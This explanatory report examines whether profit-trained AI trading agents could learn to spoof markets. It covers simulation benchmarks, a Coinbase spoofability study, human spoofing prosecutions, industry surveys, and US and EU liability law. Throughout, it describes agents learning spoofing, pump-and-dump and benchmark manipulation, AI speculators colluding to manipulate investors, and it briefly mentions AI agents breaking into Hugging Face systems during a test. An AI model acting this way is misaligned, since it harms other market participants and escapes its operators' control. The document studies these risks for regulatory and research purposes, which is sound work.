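Coletta and colleagues say this isn't market manipulation, because the orders had a good chance of trading and the aim was to expose flaws in the model. But the agent resembles the Oxford market maker who is happy for her misleading order to fill. In another simulator, the same behaviour could easily be mistaken for a discovery about real markets.

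The model's second flaw was that it priced each new sell order relative to the current best ask. If the best ask was 101 and the agent offered a few shares at 99, the model's later offers moved down too. The agent could then sell a larger amount short and profit as the price fell. Real sellers don't have to follow a small offer down like this. Giving the model more information about the market made it harder, but not impossible, to exploit through imbalance.

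### Measuring realism

Researchers usually check a simulator by comparing its output with statistical regularities of real markets, such as how often extreme price changes occur, how long orders wait before they trade, and how spreads and order sizes vary. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) collects many such measures and reports significant differences between simulated and real markets.

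These comparisons test whether the market looks right when no outside agent is trading, which Coletta and colleagues call realism in isolation. Replay passes perfectly because its output is the real data. A spoofing experiment also needs the market to respond correctly to an agent's orders, which is called interactive realism.

*LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) made the comparisons more systematic by measuring the distance between the real and generated distributions of spreads, volumes, imbalances, cancellation times and other quantities. It also trains a network to tell real books from generated ones. On generated books for Google's stock, that network scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On books from an older model with fixed arrival rates, it scored close to 1. Errors grew in all five models tested as the simulation ran longer, which matters for an agent that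 trains over whole trading days.

LOB-Bench also includes a measure of price response. For each type of event, it calculates

$$R(l) = \text{average of } \varepsilon_t\,(p_{t+l} - p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the mid-price when the event happens, $l$ is the number of steps that have passed since, and $\varepsilon_t$ is 1 for an event that should raise the price and −1 for one that should lower it. The best model's responses differed from the real ones by 2.45 ticks on average, and another model's by 126.

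Even a perfect match would be limited evidence about spoofing. The measure covers only events at the best prices, so it misses spoof orders placed further back. It also records what usually follows an order, which the order may not have caused. For example, someone who expects good news may place a large bid just before the price rises. A simulator that reproduced this pattern would also raise the price after a spoofer's bid, even though the spoofer has no news about the share.

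*DiffLOB* (Wang and Ventre, 2026) describes current generative models as "fundamentally passive". The paper's own model generates a market to match a chosen future trend, volatility, liquidity or imbalance. It can show what a buy-heavy market would look like, but a spoofer needs to know whether placing a bid would make the market buy-heavy.

### Do recent models respond correctly to an agent's trades?

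The best evidence so far comes from *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested five neural models on five Nasdaq stocks by adding an agent's market orders to the order flow each model generated. In the main test, the agent sent 100 small orders in the same direction, spaced so that they made up 10% of all market orders.

They compared the results with the square-root law, a regularity that researchers have found in many markets:

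$$\text{price change} = \sigma\, Y \left(\frac{Q}{V}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.5$$

Here $\sigma$ is the daily volatility, $Q$ is the number of shares the agent trades, $V$ is the day's total volume and $Y$ measures the strength of the effect. In real markets, $Y$ is also about 0.5.

Each test ran twice, once with the agent's orders included in the model's input and once without. The orders traded in the book both times, so the difference between the runs shows how much of the price change comes from the model's reaction and how much from the agent using up waiting orders. In all 25 combinations of model and stock, the price moved at least three times as far when the model received the orders, so these models react to an agent.

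They react far too strongly, however, and the effect doesn't fade properly. In a separate test, the researchers sent ten orders, stopped, and waited for ten times as long as the trading had taken. These are the results for shares in the chip maker AMD:

| Model | Exponent β | Strength $Y$ | Price change left at the end, as a share of its peak | Drift with no added orders (ticks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
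| S5-120M | 0.66 | 2.24 | 1.19 | −18 |
| S5-4k | 0.79 | 4.00 | 1.15 | +9 |
| Mamba3 | 0.87 | 7.65 | 1.16 | −69 |
| Mamba3-4k | 0.93 | 8.38 | 1.36 | −251 |
| GDN | 0.90 | 8.57 | 0.88 | −127 |
| Real markets | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.67 | about 0 |

In four of the five models, the price kept moving in the agent's direction after the agent stopped trading. In the fifth, the price moved back, but it also drifted so much by itself that the reversal is weak evidence. Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the models retain too little information about the recent past to return the price to its earlier level. On Electronic Arts, the only stock not in the training data, $Y$ was between 12 and 50.

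For pump-and-dump, these errors both help and hurt the agent. A price that stays up after the buying stops gives the agent more time to sell, but its own sales would also push the price down too far. The drift is also a problem because an agent could profit from a steady fall by selling first and buying back later, and somebody who looked only at its profits might think it had learned to manipulate the market.

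A model that scores well on LOB-Bench's statistics doesn't necessarily respond realistically. On Google's stock, the models with more realistic order flow tended to have exponents closer to 0.5, but on Microsoft's, their exponents tended to be further from 0.5.

The benchmark adds only market orders, so it doesn't show how these models would react to a spoof order. The same design would work with a large bid that stays in the book for a time and is then cancelled. If the price rose only in the run where the model received the bid, the model could be spoofed. Researchers would still need to compare the size of that rise with real data.

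### Could a real order book be spoofed?

In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet tried to estimate this from real orders to trade bitcoin and ether against the dollar on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The data list the time, size and price of every limit order but not who sent it.

They first trained a small neural network to predict how the mid-price would change over the next second. For each side of the book, it receives several summaries of recent limit orders in the form

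$$L = \sum_i v_i\, e^{-\beta (t - t_i)}\, e^{-\eta\, \delta_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the size of order $i$, $t - t_i$ is its age and $\delta_i$ is its distance from the market price. (β here is a rate of forgetting.) Large, recent and nearby orders therefore count most. Using three values of β and four of η gives 12 summaries per side. With six similar summaries of market orders and the spread, the network has 31 inputs. It outputs a full range of possible price changes with their probabilities, which makes it possible to estimate how likely an order is to fill.

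Fabre and Challet then added imaginary orders to the inputs and compared the predictions with and without them. Larger bids and bids closer to the best price raised the expected price change more, relative to its uncertainty. Orders of at least $50,000 had the greatest effect when placed within a few basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the best price. Some bitcoin sell orders had a statistically significant effect 10 basis points away. Bitcoin orders also changed the predictions for ether, much more clearly than ether orders changed those for bitcoin.

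These estimates are rough because each combination of size and distance uses only ten randomly chosen moments. They also come from the network's predictions rather than from orders placed in the market. As with LOB-Bench's price responses, the network may have learned that well-informed traders place large bids before the price rises.

The second step was to calculate whether a spoofer would profit. She offers an amount $q$ at the best ask, places a spoof bid of size $Q$, and after one second sells whatever she still holds by market order. In simplified notation, her expected gain from spoofing is

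$$q\,(R_{\text{spoof}} - R_{\text{honest}}) - Q\,\pi\,\ell$$

where $R$ is her average revenue per unit with and without the spoof bid, π is the chance that the bid fills, and ℓ is the loss per unit when she resells. Fabre and Challet set $q$ at $100 and used Coinbase's fees for its largest customers, which were 0.05% for market orders and nothing for limit orders that fill.

This test covered about 88 million orders placed over four days and flagged an order as suspicious if it would have given such a spoofer a positive expected gain. It flagged about 7% of all orders and 31% of the 8.6 million large ones, those of at least $4,500.

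| | Average distance from the best price (basis points) | Average size | Average price move within one second (basis points) | Share placed at the best price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large orders, suspicious | 7.45 | $25,291 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Large orders, not suspicious | 4.06 | $15,980 | 0.05 | 4.2% |
| All orders, suspicious | 6.85 | $9,661 | 0.11 | 0.13% |
| All orders, not suspicious | 1.03 | $2,042 | 0.02 | 10.1% |

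The 31% amounts to about 2.7 million orders in four days, and many of them were probably ordinary orders that a spoofer could also have used, so it is not an estimate of how much spoofing took place. Fabre and Challet show eight episodes in which suspicious orders arrived in bursts, often with similar round-number sizes, and trades followed on the other side. These episodes look more like deliberate spoofing, but they are selected examples, and nobody can confirm them without knowing the traders' identities.

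Fabre and Challet conclude that spoofers rarely use the best price, which would undermine models like the Oxford one. But their formula largely guarantees this result. On a $100 sale, avoiding the market-order fee saves five cents. If a $25,291 spoof bid fills, reselling costs $12.65 in fees alone. Even if the bid raised the chance of a sale from zero to 100%, it would be worthwhile only if its own chance of filling was below roughly 0.4%. Few orders at the best price are that unlikely to fill. If the spoofer had $10,000 to sell, the limit would be about 40%. The Oxford market maker can also avoid the fee by reselling with a limit order.

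The formula also underestimates the risk of a fill. It counts the bid as filled only if the mid-price is below the bid's price at the end of the second, but a brief dip during that second would be enough to fill it.

Fabre and Challet also give inconsistent dates. They say they selected one week, 1–7 December 2022, and trained the network on its first three days, but they date the tested orders to 4–7 December 2024. One of the years is probably a misprint. If not, they tested the network on orders placed two years after its training data.

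Despite these weaknesses, the study suggests that a simulator should let traders react to orders behind the best price. It also offers a little evidence that people keep trusting a book that may be full of spoof orders. Fabre and Challet expect spoofing to be more common on lightly regulated cryptocurrency exchanges than on stock exchanges, yet prices there still tended to move in the direction the suspicious orders implied.

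### What the spoofing studies leave out

Most of the experiments leave out traders who adapt, which makes spoofing look easier than it is. Judging by the Michigan experiments, where traders could change their strategies, adaptation would probably reduce the profit from spoofing without always eliminating it. Adaptation would also make spoofing harder to learn, because a bid that worked before might stop working.

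Leaving out surveillance has the same effect. A real exchange can identify the account behind each order, and a firm might lose access to the market long before its agent finished learning.

Simulations that give the spoofer unrealistically short delays, as Byrd's and the Michigan group's do, also make spoofing look easier than it is. In the stocks that Noble and colleagues studied, even the fastest traders needed about 29 microseconds to receive an update and respond, and around a quarter of events came less than 29 microseconds after the previous one. A real spoofer could therefore see the genuine bids ahead of hers disappear and still be unable to cancel in time. In one respect, the Oxford model makes spoofing look harder than it is, because its market maker cannot keep a bid and an offer in the book at the same time.

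The effect of competition is harder to predict. Other sellers can take advantage of the buying that a spoof bid attracts, and in Byrd's market the fastest trader reading the order book sometimes earned more than the agent did. Simulations with few fast rivals therefore make spoofing look too profitable. But competition among buyers helps a spoofer, because buyers racing to act on a signal have less time to check whether a large bid is genuine. According to research that Noble and colleagues cite, traders race to act on the same signal about once a minute in each stock, and these races account for about 20% of trading volume.

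Most of the spoofing simulations also contain only one security and one exchange, which may make spoofing look harder than it is. If bitcoin orders do influence the price of ether, an agent could place misleading bids in one market and sell in the other. An agent trading a single security cannot discover this strategy.

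## Has learned manipulation appeared in live markets?

A search of news coverage up to December 2026 found no case in which a trading system learned to spoof a real market without being designed to. The search did not cover regulators' enforcement files or exchanges' disciplinary notices, so a little-noticed case could exist there.

The closest published discussion is *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* (Hall, 2026). Joseph Hall, a securities lawyer, recalls that only a few months earlier he had treated a manipulative strategy that no human designed as a hypothetical. The attack happened outside the financial markets, in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

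There is no known case of learned manipulation in live markets. It may be rare, since few firms seem to let a learning system choose its own orders. Cases may also have gone unrecognised, because an outsider would struggle to tell a learned spoof from a programmed one.

### How investigators have caught human spoofers

An investigator who suspects learned manipulation has to establish both that the orders were spoofing and that no person designed them as spoofing. Good data can be enough to establish the first.

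*Microstructure-based manipulation* (Lee, Eom and Park, 2013) uses the complete record of orders and trades on the Korea Exchange with each account identified, data that outsiders almost never get. At the time, the exchange published the total quantity of waiting buy and sell orders but not the price of every order. An investor who wanted to sell could therefore make buying interest look stronger by placing a large buy order far below the market price, with almost no risk of it being filled.

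Lee and colleagues counted an order as spoofing if it was at least twice the previous day's average size and at least six ticks from the market price, and if the same account then placed an order on the other side and withdrew the first. According to Cartea and colleagues' summary, spoofers earned substantial extra profits and tended to choose volatile, low-priced shares in smaller and less transparent companies. They also summarise a later study of the Taiwan Futures Exchange, which found spoofing where prices and trading volumes were high, and found that it widened the spread. In the Oxford model, a wider spread makes manipulation more attractive, so spoofing may encourage more spoofing.

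Lee and colleagues inferred intent from the sequence of orders, so a learning agent that placed its large bids far enough from the market would also meet the Korean definition of spoofing. Account-level data can therefore show that spoofing took place, but not whether somebody planned it.

Prosecutors have needed other evidence for that. These are three of the best-known American cases:

| Case | What the orders looked like | What showed that a person intended it |
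| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Coscia, futures trader, convicted in 2015 | On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders filled and 0.08% of his large ones | His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" |
| Navinder Sarao, British futures trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 | Large sell orders at several prices above the market, nearly all of them cancelled | He had asked for a function that would cancel his orders if the market came close to them, and he confessed |
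| JPMorgan, settled for $920 million in 2020 | Hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in metals and US Treasury futures over eight years | The bank's traders placed the orders, and one of them admitted that he had learned the method from senior colleagues |

Coscia's case is the most useful comparison because software placed his orders. His small orders filled about 445 times as often as his large ones, and a successful learned spoofer would probably show a similar gap. But a reader of Coscia's code could also see what the large orders were for, because it contained explicit rules to cancel them after a fraction of a second, as soon as anyone filled part of one, or once the small order had traded.

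A learning trader's code would not show spoofing. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, published in 2023 by the AFM, the Dutch markets supervisor, illustrates such a trader with two instructions, one to read the current state of the market and one to take the best action for that state. Any spoofing would be spread across the numbers in a table or a neural network, so an investigator would have to run the policy to find it.

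Every well-known case has a human planner, but this is also weaker evidence against learned manipulation than it seems, because prosecutors prefer cases they can prove. A programmer's testimony or a trader's confession makes a case much easier to prove, and a spoofing pattern without any such evidence might never have reached a court.

### How many live traders use reinforcement learning?

In the most detailed survey, the Dutch regulator AFM questioned four major proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money) in 2022. Between 80% and 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures included some machine learning. None used reinforcement learning in practice, though most thought it might become promising.

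They used supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples to predict a price. The models had hundreds or thousands of inputs, but they only made predictions. A fixed rule then decided whether to send, change or cancel an order. For example, if the model predicted a higher price in one second, the rule might send a buy order. Such a model can't discover that a large bid followed by a sale is profitable, because it never chooses either action.

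The firms took this view themselves, and it seems right for the models as described. The view would be less certain if a firm also let a computer search for the most profitable settings of the fixed rule, such as order size, distance from the best price and delay before cancelling. In a market that reacted to orders, that search could produce a spoofing strategy even if nobody called it reinforcement learning. Mizuta's genetic algorithm found its pump-and-dump strategy in much the same way.

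The AFM's survey covered only a sample of very fast traders, and only algorithms that make the trading decision themselves. It left out execution algorithms, which carry out somebody else's decision, such as selling a pension fund's shares at a good price. That omission matters because some execution algorithms already use reinforcement learning in live markets. RBC Capital Markets, the investment-banking arm of a Canadian bank, launched an execution service called Aiden in 2020 and describes it as based on deep reinforcement learning. An execution algorithm with shares to sell is in the same position as the investor in the Intel simulation, who gained by spoofing, but nothing public suggests that Aiden has spoofed.

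Learned spoofing requires other traders that read the order book, and these are common in live markets. The AFM observed that the firms' models relied heavily on the book, and that volume imbalance was among their common inputs, often in several versions covering different fractions of a second. It therefore listed models being manipulated as a risk it had encountered, and models learning to manipulate as one it had not.

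It also explained why a victim might be slow to notice. If imbalance enters a model in ten combinations with other inputs, no one can easily tell how much a false imbalance contributed to a bad trade.

Newer surveys cover more firms but cover trading in less detail. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) surveyed 323 institutions and found adoption of up to 75% among large fund managers and proprietary traders. The proprietary traders used AI to predict prices and to optimise trading strategies, but "optimise" could mean reinforcement learning or something much simpler.

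In the United Kingdom, the central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises markets, published the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) in October. Its headline figure is that 86% of 196 firms use AI. The more detailed findings come from 105 firms that completed the full survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), and they describe those firms rather than the whole sector. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the breakdown for AI agents:

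| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms |
| --- | --- |
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To act within set restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

Two percent of 105 firms is about two. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to carry out high-impact actions such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments.

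JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, all among the largest firms, don't allow AI to decide trades, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

These figures make widespread learned spoofing unlikely, but they don't measure it. Many respondents were not trading firms, and in 2026 most people use "AI agent" for a system built on a language model. A firm could run a fast market-making policy trained by reinforcement learning and reasonably not count it as an agent. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as a separate category and finds it less widely used than generative or agentic AI, but its figures cover every kind of financial business. No survey since the Dutch one appears to have established how many trading firms let a policy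 trained with profit as its reward place live orders.

### What supervisors have seen and what they fear

The AFM is unusual in warning about spoofing specifically. It thinks a trading algorithm based on reinforcement learning will probably learn to manipulate the market, provided that other algorithms can be manipulated and the learner profits from doing so. The firms it interviewed also thought the risk was substantial if someone applied the technique naively.

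This is a forecast, which the AFM says is based partly on discussions with academics. On the risk of algorithms learning to manipulate, the AFM quotes the conclusion of Mizuta's simulation. Cartea and colleagues cite the AFM's concern as a reason for their research. The AFM's warning and the academic experiments are therefore not independent evidence, since both rest on simulated or theoretical markets.

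Officials at the Bank of England have made the most frequent statements since then, mostly about other dangers. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, spoke in 2024 about deep-learning traders with an unconstrained profit goal. Regulation Tomorrow (2024) reports his concern that such traders might collude, or learn to profit by amplifying market shocks. He thought these dangers explained why firms were cautious about trading with neural networks.

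In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later he again warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

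Discussing trading in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said firms were using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. She warned that this could change quickly, and that agents might react alike to the same events and make a crisis worse.

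As of late November, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them. It links those incidents to cyber and operational risks, so they are not evidence of market manipulation.

Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the experiments supervisors have started are also aimed at herding, in which many traders buy or sell together. One project, Logos, has AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. If those agents choose only what to hold, and other software turns their choices into orders, they cannot spoof. An experiment could then find no manipulation however strong the incentive was.

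Collusion between learning traders has attracted more research than spoofing has. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes a study in which AI speculators with private information could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise. The speculators can do this without communicating, by responding to one another's trades. The study, also a simulation, resembles the pump-and-dump experiments more than the spoofing ones.

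American agencies have given less public detail. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* covers an October 2026 speech in which the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices futures markets, described the agency's use of AI. Better surveillance software might help the agency find a trader that has learned to spoof, but building it doesn't imply that the agency has seen one.

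### Trading agents built on language models

Agents built on language models already trade with real money, many of them outside large firms. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a researcher who studies rivers and glaciers describes building one in April 2026, though he had never traded before. His platform reads the news, estimates how likely events are and bets on Polymarket and Kalshi, two exchanges for contracts on future events. It runs around the clock without supervision.

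He cites reports that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts are bots and that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets. These figures are weak evidence of manipulation, because a bot may follow a simple fixed rule and a profitable account may just be fast or well informed. No published study appears to have examined such agents' orders for spoofing.

If a trading agent built on a language model did spoof, it might not be a case of learned manipulation. The model was probably trained on text describing how spoofing works, so it could use the method without ever having received a reward for it. To show that training for profit led the agent to spoof, a researcher would need to compare its behaviour before and after training on trading results. Many of these agents receive no such training, because their builders use a general-purpose model and write the trading instructions in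 plain language.

### Why a case could go unseen

Public order data are anonymous, so outsiders can't link a large bid to the sale it helped. An exchange can link them, but only for orders on its own market. The AFM warns that a learning algorithm might spread its manipulation across several markets or types of asset, which would hide the pattern from any single exchange.

Even with complete data, spoofing would be hard to detect reliably because honest cancellations vastly outnumber manipulative ones. Byrd's detector made about one error in 14,000 sequences, under very favourable conditions. Suppose an exchange's detector wrongly flagged honest sequences at that rate and caught every spoof, and that one sequence in 100,000 was spoofing. In ten million sequences, it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 700, so about seven in eight alerts would be false. The proportion would probably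 be higher in live markets, where market makers constantly cancel orders.

An investigator who found a spoofer would often have no reason to ask where the strategy came from. The Dutch trading firms told the AFM that people should judge an algorithm by its orders and trades, regardless of how it chose them. This is sensible for everyday surveillance, but a compliance department that follows this rule will record a learned spoof as suspicious orders, switch the program off, and perhaps never look into how it was trained.

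The public may also not find out about learned manipulation that has been detected. A firm that catches its own agent spoofing has an obvious reason to stay quiet. If a regulator catches it first, the firm and the regulator may settle, and the published order may describe the trades without explaining how the software came to make them.

To illustrate the effect of these hurdles with invented numbers, suppose surveillance catches a learned spoofer 20% of the time, and 10% of those catches lead to a public document that identifies the behaviour as learned. Each spoofer then has a 2% chance of becoming a known case. With five spoofers in live markets, the chance of at least one known case is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With fifty, it is about 64%. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence that learned spoofing isn't common, but almost no evidence about whether a handful of agents have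 done it.

Cases may become more likely to come to light. The FCA said in October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If a trading agent started to spoof and its owner stopped it in time, that could count as a near-miss. The public would learn of it only if the FCA published the report or a summary.

### Records that would settle a case

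To establish that a live system had learned to spoof, an investigator would need most of the following:

- Every order, change, cancellation and trade from the accounts involved, on all the markets where the system traded. These would show whether it had spoofed.
- The exact version of the policy that was running at the time, since many firms update their models regularly and an older or newer version may behave differently.
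- The reward, the list of permitted actions and the information that the system received. A ready-made "spoof" action would show that the designer had supplied the method.
- Saved copies of the policy from different stages of training, with the training data or the simulator. If early copies didn't spoof and later ones did, the investigator could find out when the change happened.
- Messages, design documents and the history of changes to the code, which would reveal whether anybody had asked for the behaviour or noticed it.

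Some of these records already exist. European rules require firms that use trading algorithms to assess them every year, and the AFM announced in 2026 that it would request the resulting validation reports from some investment firms and banks. The AFM also expects firms to understand the specific risks of machine learning. A validation report might show that a firm had tested for spoofing, but it is much less likely to include the saved policies, which firms have little reason to keep once they have a better version.

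An investigator with the policy and the simulator could retrain the policy among traders who ignore the order book and see whether it stops placing large bids, a control that Byrd's experiment lacked. She could then repeat the training from scratch with different random seeds. If most of the new agents also learned to spoof, the reward and the market would be enough to explain the behaviour.

The training data could still complicate the answer. Some systems begin by imitating recorded trades, and if those records included a human spoofer, the system may have copied the method before any reward reinforced it. The firm's messages might also show that a manager noticed the large cancelled bids, saw that they were profitable and left the system running. In that case, the manager didn't design the spoofing but did choose to let it continue.

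## Is it unlawful if nobody intended it?

Suppose Anna and Ben each run a trading firm and train an agent whose only reward is profit. Neither asks for manipulation. Both agents learn to place large bids, sell to the buyers those bids attract, and then cancel the bids. Anna checks her agent's profits but never looks at its orders, so she doesn't know how it makes money. After a month, Ben looks at his agent's orders, sees that the large bids almost never fill and that his profits depend on them, and leaves the agent running.

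The agents themselves can't break the law, because the prohibitions apply only to people and companies. Anna has probably not committed spoofing under American futures law, but her firm may well have manipulated the market under European law. Ben is in serious legal trouble under both.

### The American rule

The Commodity Exchange Act, as amended by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to ...". Under guidance from the American futures regulator (CFTC, 2013), spoofing requires "some degree of intent" beyond recklessness, so negligent or accidental conduct doesn't qualify either. A trader may also cancel an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. But a partial fill doesn't automatically excuse an order, and a single episode can break the law if the trader had the required intent.

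This intent is narrower than an intent to deceive. Trade groups asked the CFTC to require a manipulative purpose, arguing that otherwise nobody could tell the banned conduct from honest trading. The CFTC refused because the statute contains no such requirement.

Spoofing is still the hardest to prove of the three practices that the same section prohibits:

| Practice | State of mind required |
| --- | --- |
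| Buying above the best available offer, or selling below the best available bid | None |
| Disrupting trading in the closing period, when the settlement price is determined | At least recklessness |
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel before execution |

Anna intended to make money and didn't know that her agent was placing bids it would cancel. Even if she was reckless, that isn't enough to establish the required intent. A prosecutor might argue that the agent's policy supplies the missing intent, because it reliably places a large bid and then cancels it. American courts often attribute an employee's intent to the company, but software is not an employee, so a court would have to extend that principle.

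Ben knows that his agent will place more large bids tomorrow and cancel them. His best defence is that knowing about a result is different from intending it. *Was that trader really spoofing?*, an article by the law firm Thompson Coburn, argues that the words "the intent to cancel" make spoofing a specific-intent crime, which requires an unqualified intention to cancel. Ben could say that he never decided to cancel any particular bid. This argument seems weak, because the profits he chose to keep depended on the cancellations. He would probably lose a civil case brought by the CFTC. A criminal conviction would be harder to secure, since a jury would have to find intent beyond reasonable doubt.

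The rule also gives Anna a reason not to look at her agent's orders. If she looks and understands them, she has to stop the agent or end up in Ben's position. American courts limit this tactic by treating people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but a prosecutor would have to show that Anna already suspected something.

Other American rules have a lower threshold. During the closing period, recklessness is enough, and even orders that nobody fills can break the law by sending false signals. The CFTC defines recklessness as a departure from ordinary care so large that it is very hard to believe the person was unaware of what she was doing. Anna might meet that definition if she had ignored an exchange's questions about her cancelled bids. Simply failing to test would look more like negligence.

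The spoofing provision also covers only the markets that the CFTC oversees, mainly futures and swaps, but the agents studied by Byrd and by Cartea and colleagues trade shares. For shares, the authorities can use the general fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, and the CFTC cites court decisions that accept some forms of recklessness under that rule. The lack of intent therefore protects Anna more against a charge of spoofing futures than against other charges.

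### The European rule

Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024), placing an order is market manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. This part of the article doesn't mention intent or knowledge. The omission looks deliberate, because the same article bans spreading misleading information only where the person "knew, or ought to have known" that it was misleading. A separate paragraph confirms that the ban covers orders and cancellations by trading algorithms.

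A firm has a defence if it can establish both that it acted for legitimate reasons and that it followed an accepted market practice, meaning one that a national regulator has formally approved. Anna's wish to make money would not be enough.

Anna's firm is therefore liable if its bids were misleading, but her own liability is less certain. Article 12 extends liability, in accordance with national law, to people who "participate in the decision to carry out activities" for a company. Anna decided to run the agent but not to spoof, and a court could decide either way on whether the phrase covers her. Ben's decision to leave the agent running fits the phrase much better. He is also more likely than Anna to be prosecuted, because a separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize market manipulation, at least in serious cases where the offender acted intentionally.

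Removing intent from the definition makes it harder to say what a false signal is, since honest traders cancel orders too. The annex to the Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), lists warning signs that don't necessarily amount to manipulation on their own. The preamble to the European Commission's longer list, in the copy published by Gibraltar Laws, describes its examples the same way. So even trading that perfectly matches the spoofing pattern in the Commission's list is only evidence of manipulation.

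A human spoofer's bid is misleading because she doesn't want to buy. Anna's lawyer could argue that nobody at the firm meant to place a bid they didn't want filled, and that the bid was binding while it stood. The best answer is that the bid showed demand that the policy would withdraw before most sellers could trade against it. A regulator could support this with the agent's fill rates, or with the control described earlier, retraining the agent among traders who ignore the order book. European law therefore still raises the question of purpose, but a regulator can answer it from the agent's behaviour without proving what Anna was thinking.

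The difference between the American and European definitions of spoofing matters even when the builder fully understands the strategy. The Oxford market maker sometimes wants her large order to fill. She then doesn't intend to cancel it before execution, so she falls outside the American definition. She is still at risk under the European one, because she wants to trade one unit but displays many more.

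### The duty to test

European firms also have duties before an algorithm sends its first order. The main ones are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually known as RTS 6. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must have testing methods that ensure the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". It must run these tests in an environment separate from its live systems, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm remains fully responsible even if it bought the software.

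The United Kingdom kept these rules after leaving the EU. The British text, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), also requires firms to have an automated system that monitors their own orders for signs of manipulation and produces alerts by the next trading day. Under its article on annual reviews, whose current version dates from October 2025, senior management must approve the yearly validation report, and the firm must correct any deficiencies it identifies.

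Anna's lack of intent is her main defence in the United States, but under RTS 6 it is evidence against her firm, because testing was supposed to prevent the agent from doing things its builder did not intend. A regulator could act on that failure without proving that any order misled anyone.

It is less clear how much testing is enough. Suppose Anna had tested the agent carefully on recorded orders, which don't react to it. The test would show some odd, unprofitable orders and no sign that they misled anyone. The articles on testing don't explicitly require simulated traders to react, but they do require a firm to adapt its tests to the markets where it will use the algorithm. A regulator could reasonably argue that a test without reactions fails this requirement.

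Arguing that the spoofing was no longer "unintended" once he had accepted it would not help Ben. Under the surveillance rules, monitoring staff must report possible violations to the compliance department, which must assess them and act, if necessary by reporting the orders to the regulator. A firm that sees the pattern and does nothing breaks those rules, whatever its agent's original purpose was.

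These rules are hard to apply to an agent that keeps learning while it trades. RTS 6 requires new tests before a "substantial update", and records of who made and approved each material change to the software. But such an agent changes its own policy a little after every trade, and each change may look too small to be substantial. The policy could drift from honest trading into spoofing without anyone approving an update. An annex to the AFM's report on machine learning lists the articles of RTS 6 that may be harder to satisfy when nobody can explain an algorithm's decisions.

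### Does the black box defeat the law?

The best-known argument that existing law is inadequate comes from Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets: Why the "Black Box" Matters*. They focus on trading systems that teach themselves and whose decisions nobody can fully explain. Traditional liability depends on linking a harmful act to a person's intent and conduct. That link may be impossible to prove if an agent finds the manipulative strategy by itself and its builder can't explain it. A later article, *AI trading and the limits of the EU MAR enforcement regime*, extends the criticism to European enforcement. It argues that the rest of the market, not the wrongdoers, bears the cost of manipulation by AI, and it questions whether the current penalties deter anyone.

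This argument is strong against the American spoofing provision, as Anna's case shows, but weaker against the European definition. Even if nobody can interpret the neural network, the exchange has a record of every order the network placed there, and an investigator can rerun the policy under different conditions. Opacity is also no defense for Ben, who understood the pattern from the orders alone. In Europe, detecting the spoofing is likely to be the bigger obstacle.

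A builder's lack of intent also matters less for some other forms of manipulation, such as benchmark manipulation, which agents learned in Shearer and Rauterberg's simulated market. Such an agent misleads with real trades, which the American definition of spoofing doesn't cover, but recklessness may be enough to make them unlawful if they disrupt the closing period. In Europe, Article 12 bans any behaviour that "manipulates the calculation of a benchmark", and that phrase doesn't require knowledge. The legal gap is therefore widest for spoofing in American futures markets.

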